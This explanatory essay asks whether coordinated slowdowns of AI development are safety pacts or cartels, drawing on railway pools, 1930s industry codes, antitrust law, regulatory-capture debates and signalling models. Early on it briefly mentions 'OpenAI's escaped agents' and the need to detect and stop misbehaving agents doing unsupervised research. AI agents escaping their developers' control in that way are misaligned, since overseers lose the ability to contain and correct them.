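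Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or hold back. If both race, each earns 2. If both hold back, each earns 4. If one races alone, it earns 5 and the other earns 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so both race and earn 2, although each would earn 4 if both kept an agreement to hold back.

These numbers would apply equally to two bakeries that agree to bake less bread and charge more for it, and to two AI companies that agree to spend longer on testing. The agreements differ only in how they affect everyone else.

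| What the companies do | Company A | Company B | Outsiders, if the product is bread | Outsiders, if the product could cause a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 10 | −2 |
| A races alone | 5 | 1 | 7 | −1 |
| B races alone | 1 | 5 | 7 | −1 |
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

If the bakeries hold back, they gain 4 between them and their customers lose 6, so the town is worse off by 2. In the last column, outsiders get the same benefits from the product (10, 7 or 4), but their expected harm from a possible disaster is 12 if both companies race, 8 if one does and 2 if neither does. An expected harm of 12 could mean a 2 per cent chance of losing 600. If both companies hold back, outsiders avoid 10 in expected harm and lose 6 in benefits, so they gain 4.

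With these payoffs, outsiders gain only if the agreement prevents more than 6 of expected harm. If it prevents between 2 and 6, society as a whole gains, but the companies gain more than that total and outsiders lose. Two companies that sincerely overestimated the danger would therefore harm the public much as a cartel does. Judging whether outsiders gain requires an estimate of the danger, and many of the people best placed to estimate it are employed by the companies.

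Both agreements are also hard to keep, because each member does best if it races while the others hold back. American railways had this problem in the nineteenth century, and some turned to the government for help.

### Railways that could not keep their word

A railway has to pay for its track and stations whether or not its trains are full, and one more wagon of grain costs very little to carry. When traffic was short, railways accepted almost any price rather than run wagons empty. Competing lines cut their prices until none covered its full costs, then formed pools that gave each an agreed share of the traffic or the revenue.

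From 1879, a railway pool called the Joint Executive Committee divided the grain traffic from Chicago to the Atlantic coast among its members. A member could take more than its share by secretly giving a large shipper a discount, and the others would notice only that their own traffic had fallen. The agreement broke down several times between 1880 and 1886. The economist Robert Porter later estimated that prices were about two-thirds higher when the agreement held than during the price wars. Courts would not enforce such agreements, so a railway could not sue a partner that cheated.

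Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that railway executives had been among the main supporters of federal regulation, because they hoped it would succeed where the pools had failed. The Act forbade secret discounts and made railways publish their prices, which made cheating easier to detect. But it banned pools, which is hard to reconcile with Kolko's account. It also restricted charging more for a short journey than for a longer one on the same line, which farmers and small-town merchants had complained about.

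Later economists disputed Kolko's claim. Thomas Gilligan, William Marshall and Barry Weingast (1989) described the Act as a bargain in Congress between several interests, in which both short-distance shippers and railways gained something. Robin Prager (1989) looked at share prices. If investors had expected the Act to help the railways, railway shares should have risen when its passage became more likely, but Prager found little sign of this for the industry as a whole. Railways made up most of the New York stock market at the time, so there were few other shares to compare them with.

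The railways may still have benefited for a while. Paul MacAvoy, another economist, found that prices on the eastern lines were steadier after 1887, until court decisions in the 1890s weakened the new commission. Most plausibly, many railways wanted a federal law, got one they had not designed, and still found its rule on published prices useful.

### Codes of fair competition

In 1933 the government went much further than the railways had persuaded it to go. The National Industrial Recovery Act exempted industries from competition law if they followed a "code of fair competition" that the president had approved. Prices and wages had collapsed in the Depression, and the Act's supporters partly blamed ruinous competition. The National Recovery Administration supervised more than 500 codes in under two years. Trade associations, where the largest firms usually had the most influence, drafted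 most of them.

The first code, for cotton textiles, abolished child labour in the mills and set a minimum wage and a 40-hour week. It also barred mills from running their machines for more than two 40-hour shifts a week, which limited output and supported prices. Because the code combined a reform the public badly wanted with a rule a cartel would have written, anyone who opposed the rule seemed to oppose the reform.

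Other codes set minimum prices directly. In 1934 a New Jersey tailor, Jacob Maged, went to jail for pressing a suit for 35 cents when his trade's code required 40. A review board led by Clarence Darrow concluded that year that the codes favoured big companies over small ones. The Supreme Court struck the system down in May 1935, a few weeks before the Act was due to expire.

Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian (2004) blamed these policies, and the ones that replaced them, for much of the slowness of America's recovery. Their estimate depends heavily on their model of the economy, and other economists dispute it. But the episode is a warning about AI, because the codes worked as cartels despite state approval. Officials had to review hundreds of drafts quickly and knew far less about each industry than the people who wrote the codes.

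### What Amodei proposed

The main proposal for slowing AI development comes from Dario Amodei's September essay. Amodei says he wrote it because AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, which could leave companies unable to understand or control their own systems, and because OpenAI's escaped agents showed what a badly behaved group of agents would attempt. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk now if slowing down gave them an extra year or two.

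Amodei says that "pacing" does not mean stopping. Companies would go on training models but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outside examiners would confirm that they had done so. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access an employee has.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
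- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Only the second step needs an exemption. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would require government support.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, is mostly about legislation, including the speed limit on AI that builds better AI. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" there, but says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says his proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. That seems too strong, since Altman welcomed the first essay, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on the day the second appeared.

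If Congress ordered every developer to slow down, the companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement among themselves, so they would not need an exemption from competition law. They could also lobby for the order together. In a 1961 case about railways that had campaigned jointly for laws against truckers, the Supreme Court held that competition law does not punish companies for petitioning the government, even if they hope to hurt a competitor. A law could still favour the companies that asked for it, but legislators would set its terms in public and could make them stricter than the companies wanted.

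### What the law says about safety as an excuse

The Sherman Act of 1890, a US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering justifications. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against the ways it may help competition.

Safety is hard to place on either side of that scale. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled on an engineers' society's ethical code that barred members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider this argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and the society was in effect arguing that competition itself was bad. An AI company that defended a slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous would have much the same difficulty.

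Judges have reason to be suspicious. In the 1980s a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring, afraid of competition from plastic pipes, helped to pack a fire-safety association's meeting with new members who voted to keep plastic out of the association's model code. In 1969 the US government sued the American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint programme on pollution controls to delay introducing those controls. The carmakers settled without admitting this. Their case is the closest to AI, because the agreement was about how fast to develop a technology and allegedly made the public less safe.

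The government has withdrawn its 2000 guidelines on how companies may work with competitors, according to a comment from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets. In March 2026 a writer for Lawfare, a legal publication, proposed new guidance applying the rule of reason to good-faith safety research. The following month Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but did not want companies to break the rules on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

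AI companies would take a greater legal risk by agreeing not to build their next models than by sharing a method for catching a deceptive one. American antitrust law gives registered joint research some protection, including lower damages if the members lose in court. But that protection does not cover agreements that restrict the members' other research, as a slowdown would. In a later article, the Lawfare writer says a coordinated pause raises this legal problem in its sharpest form. He quotes one leading developer as saying that it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner".

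### The request and the lawsuit

Anthropic had asked for guidance on safety coordination as early as 2023, and the requests became more ambitious in 2026. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in that year's defence bill before the September essay appeared. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a "broad exemption" that would cover a coordinated slowdown. "Moat" is business slang for anything that keeps competitors away.

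The difference between narrow and broad matters because Amodei had publicly asked only for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

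On 18 September, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow improvements to their competing products. The customers asked for three times their losses and a court order ending the agreement. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they believe a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

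The complaint relies on public statements and press reports and does not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake. As Stan describes it, the plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. This would be an awkward rule for courts to adopt, since asking permission would create evidence that companies colluding quietly would avoid. The plaintiffs also have to show that the companies made an agreement. Several executives saying they would like to slow down does not amount to their companies promising one another to do it, although weeks of private meetings make the claim more plausible.

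Price-fixers normally act in secret, so openness is some evidence against the cartel charge. The evidence is not strong, because AT&T's Theodore Vail also explained his monopoly plan in print.

Competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted official guidance. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought regulators had neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against gains in safety. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. After Anthropic revealed Mythos, a coalition formed to defend against cyberattacks. ProMarket, a publication about competition, recommended the same letters to keep that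 coalition from becoming a front for a cartel.

A letter is quick and easy to withdraw, but it binds only the department, so the four customers could have sued anyway. If a slowdown is worth having, guidance may not be enough to get one. In that case, Congress would have to order it or protect the companies from private lawsuits for a limited set of acts.

### Are the companies just losing money?

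Some critics think the companies want relief from competition and are using safety to get it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026) quotes a demand that the companies stop pretending they need the law suspended "so you can form a cartel". *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are spending money.

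AI companies have costs something like those of railways, since training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. Goldstein and Salib (2026) discuss this comparison in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. If customers see little difference between two models, the companies that make them will cut prices and may never recover the cost of training. Each must then train a better model to win customers back. A company stuck in that race would like everyone to train less often, however dangerous it thought AI was.

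The financial evidence is mixed. Anthropic's November securities filing showed a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A slowdown would let it rent fewer computers at those prices. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of "everything happening with safety", but a company with weak finances would also have wanted to wait.

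However, both companies have promised to pay for enormous amounts of computing for years. Suppose a developer is committed to $40 billion of computing a year and uses half of it for training. An agreement that halves its training frees $10 billion of computing a year. If customers are waiting for more access to its existing models, it can sell them that capacity and profit from the slowdown. Otherwise, it pays $10 billion a year for idle machines and gives up the better model that might have brought in more customers. Investors have also valued these companies on the expectation of rapid growth, so slower progress could lower their share prices just as Anthropic prepares to sell shares.

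The timing slightly supports the companies' own explanation. The essay followed two months of alarming incidents, and more than 1,200 employees had already petitioned for a way to slow down. Many of them presumably own shares, so they are not neutral, but a chief executive could not easily orchestrate concern among that many people. Karpf, a critic, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay going public.

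Amodei answers the charge partly by pointing to the kind of federal law he wants. It would be a floor that states could build on in most areas, and obeying it would not protect companies from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company seeking protection would have asked for the opposite on both points. Amodei also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, who agrees with him about states and lawsuits, says this is sometimes true and sometimes not.

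Both explanations can be right, and a safety pact that also saved its members money would be easier to keep. The public should care more about what the pact allows its members to do than about which explanation is right.

### Terms that would separate a safety pact from a cartel

A safety agreement doesn't need to mention prices, customers or salaries, so a clause about any of them should count heavily against it. Leaving out prices is not enough, though, because the grain pool raised prices just by dividing up traffic. AI companies compete mostly on what their models can do, so an agreement to limit capabilities also limits the product.

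A more useful question is whether a company can escape the limit by becoming safer. An agreement to cap computing until 2028 restrains careful and careless companies alike. But if companies agree not to let AI run their research unsupervised until an examiner confirms that they can detect and stop misbehaving agents, the limit ends for each company when it solves that problem. The first company to solve it gets ahead, which gives all of them a reason to work on safety. Amodei's definition of pacing is closer to this second kind of agreement, although a "speed limit" could be either.

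Outside verification is essential, but a cartel would welcome it too. The grain pool failed because members could not see one another's discounts, and the law that made railways publish their prices probably helped them cooperate. Evaluators should therefore tell officials whether a company has kept to the limit without telling its rivals what the company is training or when it plans to release it.

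Evaluators also need independence. Karpf points out that bank supervisors work inside banks by law, while Anthropic's evaluators would be there by invitation. He asks who would pay them, and expects that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the staff around them do will end up applying for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accountants who approved the energy company's books before it collapsed. A law that guaranteed evaluators access and paid them from an industry-wide levy would resolve much of this, though the salary gap would remain.

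Membership should be open to any developer on the same terms, and the form of the limit matters just as much. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on some measure of ability and a competitor's scores 80. If the agreement lets each company improve by 20 per cent a year, they can reach 120 and 96 after one year, and the gap widens from 20 points to 24. If it sets a common ceiling of 120, the competitor can catch up. A leader that proposes the ceiling is therefore giving up an advantage that equal percentages would protect.

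A ceiling does little to restrain developers who stay outside the agreement. If they can exceed it, members lose customers and the public gets less safety than the agreement promised. A cartel has the same problem and would also want the state to bind outsiders, so a request for universal coverage does not distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel. The difference is whether outsiders would face a safety requirement they could meet or a barrier to entry.

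Finally, the exemption should expire. The industrial codes of 1933 had a two-year limit, so Congress at least had to look at them again. In 1948 Congress exempted railway price agreements from competition law, over President Truman's veto, without setting an end date, and did not seriously cut the exemption back until 1980. The danger from AI may well outlast any date legislators choose now, so they would need a way to renew the exemption. Officials could renew it every year or two if they published evidence that the danger remained and that the agreement was reducing it. The companies should not be able to renew it themselves.

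## Inferring motive from what a company asks for

People who distrust the AI companies often judge a proposal by who is making it. Their argument usually has four steps:

- The company would profit from a certain rule.
- The company is asking for that rule.
- Companies ask for what profits them.
- The request is therefore an attempt at regulatory capture.

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf discussed the accusation in a 2025 article on AI safety and regulatory capture. The accusation's first three steps are often roughly true, so it is easy to miss that the conclusion does not follow from them.

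### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalled that many of them already knew it, and that some companies were afraid he would get rid of rules that cost them money. He explained this by comparison with American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for a day. Regulators were content too, since the laws were simple to administer.

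Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that bootleggers care about a rule's details. Baptists might support a ban on drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers would not, because they want less competition and just as much drinking.

In Yandle's story the bootleggers and the Baptists are different people, but one company can be both. A chief executive may be frightened of what the next model could do and notice that compulsory tests would help the company financially. Yandle came close to this case when he described bootleggers in "Baptist costumes" in the climate debates of the 1990s. Corn growers whose ethanol subsidy was under attack had begun to praise ethanol's effect on global warming. Some of the growers may have believed it, although the word "costumes" implies pretence.

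Mixed motives can also bias a company's requests without making any of them dishonest. Suppose a company's researchers believe that ten rules would make AI safer, and that five of them would also raise its profits. If its lobbyists push only for those five, every request is sincere, but a cynic would have predicted the same list. Outsiders would learn more about the company from the five rules it believes in and never mentions, but they rarely hear about those rules.

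### The accusation

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's story to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023. Andreessen (2023) identified the bootleggers as chief executives who wanted "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" that start-ups and open models could not challenge. He thought many of the Baptists were sincere but that bootleggers win. His example was the American banking law of 2010, after which the largest banks grew larger. They could have grown for many reasons, though, and the law also made investors less confident that the government would rescue the banks again.

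Andreessen extended the charge to researchers and campaigners, saying that anyone with a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" was probably a bootlegger. By that standard, a fire inspector would be one too, since inspectors are paid to warn people about fire risks. But Andreessen also wrote that impugning people's motives was not enough, and he went on to argue that the danger was imaginary.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, who called himself "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory, according to *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025). *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also blamed the company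 for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) described the fight as being as much about state rules as federal ones.

A month later Transformer, a publication about AI policy, obtained a draft executive order for challenging state AI laws in court. The draft blamed the laws of California and Colorado on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". This is a poor explanation of Colorado's law, which is mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending.

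Some critics make the charge without concluding that the government should leave AI alone. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The article appeared four days after Amodei's plan for slowing the industry.

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies' safety work itself, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, can steer officials towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a larger fire cannot cross it. On their account, companies describe their tests as rigorous enough to rely on, but say that the science of testing is too young for binding law. Anthropic used the second argument in 2024 when it advised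 California against legislating "too prescriptively, too early".

Yew and Judge focus more on how the safety work affects regulation than on what the companies intend, and they do not say that the work is ineffective. Their claim is easier to defend than Sacks's, but even if it is entirely right, it does not show that anyone at Anthropic had a bad motive.

Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to get more rules, while Yew and Judge think safety research helps companies like Anthropic get fewer. Both could be partly right, since a company may want some rules and not others. But anyone who finds asking for rules and resisting them equally suspicious should be able to say what an honest company would have done differently.

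### The replies

The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei also rejected the charge and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance, and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. Most of this did not answer the charge, because a company can agree with the government about many things and still want a particular rule for its own profit. Anthropic had a better answer, which is that the California law it supported spares most of the start-ups Sacks was worried about.

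Another reply is that the accusers have interests of their own. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the capture charge "a convenient line" for accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, makes its money by investing in companies that new rules might burden. Transformer noted that the legal theory in the draft order, that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states, closely resembled one the firm had published two months earlier. This does not show that the firm influenced the order, since lawyers have long used the same theory against other state laws. But if having an interest in the outcome is enough to prove that Anthropic is acting out of self-interest, it proves the same about its accusers.

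Opposing regulation can be as self-interested as asking for it. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* sorted 100 articles, published around the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and three international summits, into 27 patterns of corporate influence. It found 249 cases, and the claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common. The count reflects what writers noticed around those four events, so it cannot show which tactics worked, and regulation may in fact stifle innovation in a given case. Still, the count fits the fear of weak rules that experts expressed in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*.

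### Where the argument fails

It is often hard to know whether a company would profit from a rule. A rule can cost a large firm less than its rivals and still hurt the firm if too many buyers leave when prices rise, and its executives may not know in advance how many will.

Some of the profit may also be harmless. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses a game between the creator of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. If a regulator sets suitable safety standards for both, each can count on the other to do its part. Safety and performance are then higher than with no regulation, and the companies can gain as well. A model with two companies shows only that it is possible for a rule to benefit the companies it regulates without harming anyone else.

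Critics are often vague about what the company has requested. An executive who tells Congress that AI needs regulation has not asked for any particular legal text. If Yandle is right that bootleggers profit from the details, a critic should be able to point to the clause that the company would profit from.

Companies usually ask for what profits them, but not always. Established drug companies fought the American drug laws that later favoured them, and Anthropic gave up Pentagon business to keep two restrictions. If we assume that every request is self-interested, no evidence could clear a company.

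A company can make a purely greedy request without attempting capture, which by Carpenter and Moss's standard means pulling policy away from the public interest. A company that makes seat belts would profit from a law requiring them in every car, and the law would still save lives. The four-step argument justifies only reading a company's proposal with extra care.

### Signs that are too expensive to copy

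If we can learn little about a company's motive from what it asks for, we may learn more from a costly signal, such as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when such signals can be trusted. In his example, an employer cannot tell productive applicants, who are worth 2 to the employer, from less productive ones, who are worth 1. Getting an amount *y* of education takes effort equivalent to *y*/2 in pay for the productive applicants and *y* for the others. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else.

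Getting the education therefore raises anyone's pay by 1. If the employer requires 1.5 units, the education costs productive applicants 0.75, so they get it, and costs the others 1.5, so they don't. If the employer requires 0.8 units, everybody gets the education, and if it requires 2.5, nobody does. Either way, the employer can't tell the two groups apart. Only a requirement between 1 and 2 units separates them, and it does so even if the education teaches nothing useful for the job.

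A company's support for a strict safety bill can work in the same way. Suppose the bill would cost any large developer $300 million, and that being trusted by legislators is worth $150 million. A company that cares about safety also values the lower risk of a disaster, say as much as it values $200 million. It gains $350 million in all and supports the bill. A company that cares only about its market position gains $150 million, so it opposes the bill or stays quiet. The sign separates them as long as

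value of being trusted < cost of the sign < value of being trusted + value the company places on safety.

The sign can fail in two ways. If Congress is about to write a major AI law, the trust of legislators might be worth $400 million, and both companies would support the bill. The sign would then be useless just when legislators most wanted to rely on it. It also fails if the bill would shift $200 million of business from smaller rivals to the large developer. The company that cares only about its market position then gains $350 million too, so it supports the bill just as the sincere one does. This is why a request for a profitable rule is poor evidence of motive.

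### How far a sign should change an opinion

Suppose 100 companies want a rule mainly for safety and another 100 want it mainly for market position. A company picked at random from these 200 has a 50 per cent chance of wanting the rule mainly for safety.

Now suppose that 80 per cent of the safety companies publish essays about the dangers of AI, and so do 60 per cent of the others. That makes 140 companies with essays, of which 80 are safety companies. Knowing that a company has published such an essay therefore raises the chance from 50 to

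80 ÷ (80 + 60) = 57 per cent.

Suppose another sign is rarer. Only 40 per cent of the safety companies show it, but only 5 per cent of the others do. Among the 45 companies with this sign, 40 are safety companies, so the chance rises to

40 ÷ (40 + 5) = 89 per cent.

The rarer sign is much stronger evidence because so few companies other than the safety companies show it. A company without it still has a 39 per cent chance of being a safety company, since 60 of the safety companies and 95 of the others lack it.

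We can treat a request for a profitable rule in the same way. If 90 per cent of companies seeking market position would make the request, and 70 per cent of companies seeking safety would too, then learning that a company made it lowers the chance that the company is seeking safety from 50 to 44 per cent. This gives Sacks's inference some support, but the gap between the two groups would have to be much bigger to justify how confident he sounded.

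The conclusion also depends on the reader's initial estimate. A reader who starts with a 20 per cent estimate that a company is motivated by safety should move to 67 per cent after seeing the rare sign, but only to 25 per cent after reading the essay. Weak signs can add up if they are independent, and two like the essay would raise an estimate of 50 per cent to 64 per cent. But one good communications team can produce both, and then the second adds almost nothing.

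These percentages are invented, and there are too few frontier developers to measure the real ones. Dividing companies into two groups is also a simplification, because most have mixed motives. It is still useful to ask how often a company that wanted only market position would do the same thing.

### Signs in the terms a company supports

The first sign is who bears the cost. A company that pays for safety measures while its rivals do not cannot be doing so to raise its rivals' costs. But a company can fake this by announcing a delay to a product that was not ready, or by spending a sum that only sounds large. For a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue, $100 million is about half a day's sales. A company may also refuse to go first even if it is sincere, because it expects a less careful rival to take its customers.

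A company can also accept a real loss and still profit overall, so looking only at the loss can make it seem to be making a sacrifice. Yandle describes how the timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres to protect the northern spotted owl. Similar restrictions closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers, which pushed up the price of lumber, and Weyerhaeuser's profit for one quarter rose 81 per cent to $86.6 million. The company also employed biologists to look for owls on land it did not own.

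A better question is therefore whether the rule binds its sponsor hardest. Yandle's clues to bootleggers include exemptions for existing plants and stricter standards for new ones. His favourite example is the American clean air law of 1977, which required costly smoke-cleaning equipment at every new coal-fired power station, whether or not it burned dirty coal. Miners of the dirtier eastern coal and most environmental groups celebrated the law. In AI, a similar clause might exempt models already on sale, or require a safety technique that the sponsor invented instead of a result that any technique could achieve. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, expects early companies to lobby for standards that favour their own technical approach. Later companies would copy that approach for protection, and better approaches might never be tried.

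When a company backs a law that copies safety measures it adopted long before anyone required them, it can look as if the company is seeking a commercial advantage. But we would see the same law if the company had cared about safety all along. It would help to know when the company adopted the measures and whether a law was already likely at the time.

How a company's proposal would treat newcomers is another clue, but the sponsor gives up little by being generous to very small companies, because they are not serious competitors. How the proposal would treat the company just behind the leader is more informative. If a proposed threshold or deadline would apply to that company and few others, the sponsor should have to explain why.

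A company's support for restricting open models is weak evidence of its motive, because people who fear misuse and companies that sell closed models both have reason to want restrictions. Requests for leniency are just as hard to interpret. Yew and Judge note that Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and that companies can gain from vague definitions of "open". A better sign of motive is whether a closed-model company offers developers of open models a realistic way to comply, such as a test they could pass before release.

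Support for enforcement is a sign of sincerity only when the company supports enforcement against itself. Yandle's bootleggers want the police to close every bar, and they even rely on the Baptists to watch for violations. An AI company could show sincerity by accepting liability for the harm its models cause, with no low cap on damages, or by accepting independent evaluators whom it does not choose and who can publish what they find. Yew and Judge compare company-funded evaluation to banks paying credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own bonds.

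A company could still fake this by endorsing liability in general while its lobbyists try to narrow the definition of "harm". It might also support strict liability because smaller rivals could not afford the insurance. But an honest company may resist an evaluator for fear that trade secrets or dangerous information will leak.

### Signs in what a company does

Public statements commit a company to little, so it helps to compare them with what the company tells officials in private. Useful evidence includes suggested amendments, letters to committees and the positions of trade associations it funds. A company that wants a rule for safety reasons has little reason to ask for a weaker one in private. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points to OpenAI's lobbying in Europe to keep its models out of the "high risk" category while it was calling for regulation elsewhere.

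A company may want a narrower text because the original would not work, or because it expects the bill to fail without a compromise. One check is whether it gives the same explanation in public once the draft comes out. But a more careful company could leave the weakening to a trade association, so that its own letters look consistent. Outsiders also see private drafts mostly through leaks and public-records requests, so a company whose drafts never surface may just have been lucky.

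Conduct after a rule becomes law is harder to fake, partly because the company must keep it up for years. A company that wanted the rule for safety should comply promptly, support the regulator's budget and resist attempts to weaken the law. One that wanted protection from competitors would probably defend the parts that burden newcomers and seek exceptions for itself. However, full compliance with a weak rule proves nothing about motive, and a lawsuit may be a reasonable response to an official who has misread the statute. This evidence comes too late for legislators voting on that law, but it should affect how much they trust the company next time.

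### When the wording matters more than the motive

Legislators who can estimate a finished law's effects do not need to know whether fear or greed produced it. A badly designed rule can do harm even when the company proposing it is sincere. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* presents a model in which a weak standard that covers only the specialists who adapt a general-purpose AI can make the final product less safe than no standard at all. The general-purpose developer could propose that rule in good faith, believing that the risk comes from how people use AI.

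Motive matters more when officials will rely on the company after the law passes to help write the tests, report its own accidents or interpret a vague duty. It matters most when the company knows something that officials cannot check. Callander cites his work with Li on AI companies that know more than the government about possible harms. Getting that information from companies that hope to profit from AI is hard, and it is harder when more of them are competing.

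Callander's remedies do not depend on finding an honest company. Congress could give one agency clear authority over AI, so that companies could not choose the friendliest regulator. He would prefer Congress to act before the industry becomes powerful enough to prevent it. He concedes that companies might capture the agency, and the Civil Aeronautics Board shows that a regulator of a single industry can come to protect it. He also suggests keeping the industry divided, for example by separating the companies with the most money from those with the most jobs and public sympathy.

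Companies that disagree would lobby against one another and reveal information in the process. AI companies already disagree enough for officials to use this, by asking Meta what is wrong with Anthropic's draft and asking Anthropic what Meta left out. The companies will not correct one another on a clause that helps them all, such as a cap on damages, so legislators need people outside the industry to read those clauses.

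## The companies' record against the signs

None of the large developers does well on every sign, and the record on Google and Meta is too thin to apply some of them. It is fair to ask the same questions of all four companies considered here. Did the company accept a burden that its rivals avoided? Did it support rules that officials could enforce against it? Did it ask for the same things in private as in public? Did it keep its promises once doing so hurt its business?

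### What OpenAI told European officials

In June 2023 TIME magazine published documents on OpenAI's lobbying over the European Union's AI Act, obtained from the European Commission under freedom-of-information rules. In 2022 legislators were considering an amendment that would have classed as "high-risk" any system producing text or images that people might mistake for human work. High-risk systems face heavy duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. OpenAI's representatives raised the issue with Commission officials in June 2022. In September the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave the makers of general-purpose models lighter duties.

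A month before that vote, Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. The two positions do not strictly conflict. The licence he proposed would have applied only above a capability threshold that GPT-3 would probably not have reached, and a rule about whether writing looks human would have covered a lot of harmless software. OpenAI's choice of GPT-3 as its example is harder to defend. The company was reassuring officials about a two-year-old model when it already had a much stronger one, GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022.

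Google and Microsoft had similarly lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on businesses that apply a model to a risky use. That moves the cost from the developer to its customers, many of them small. In the model of weak regulation described earlier, this arrangement can make the final product less safe. TIME found that some of OpenAI's suggested changes had made it into the text, but other companies had asked for similar ones, so the documents do not show that OpenAI caused the changes.

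In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing added little burden, since the Act's duties apply anyway, and Meta's public position at least matched the one its interests suggest it held in private.

### Two California bills

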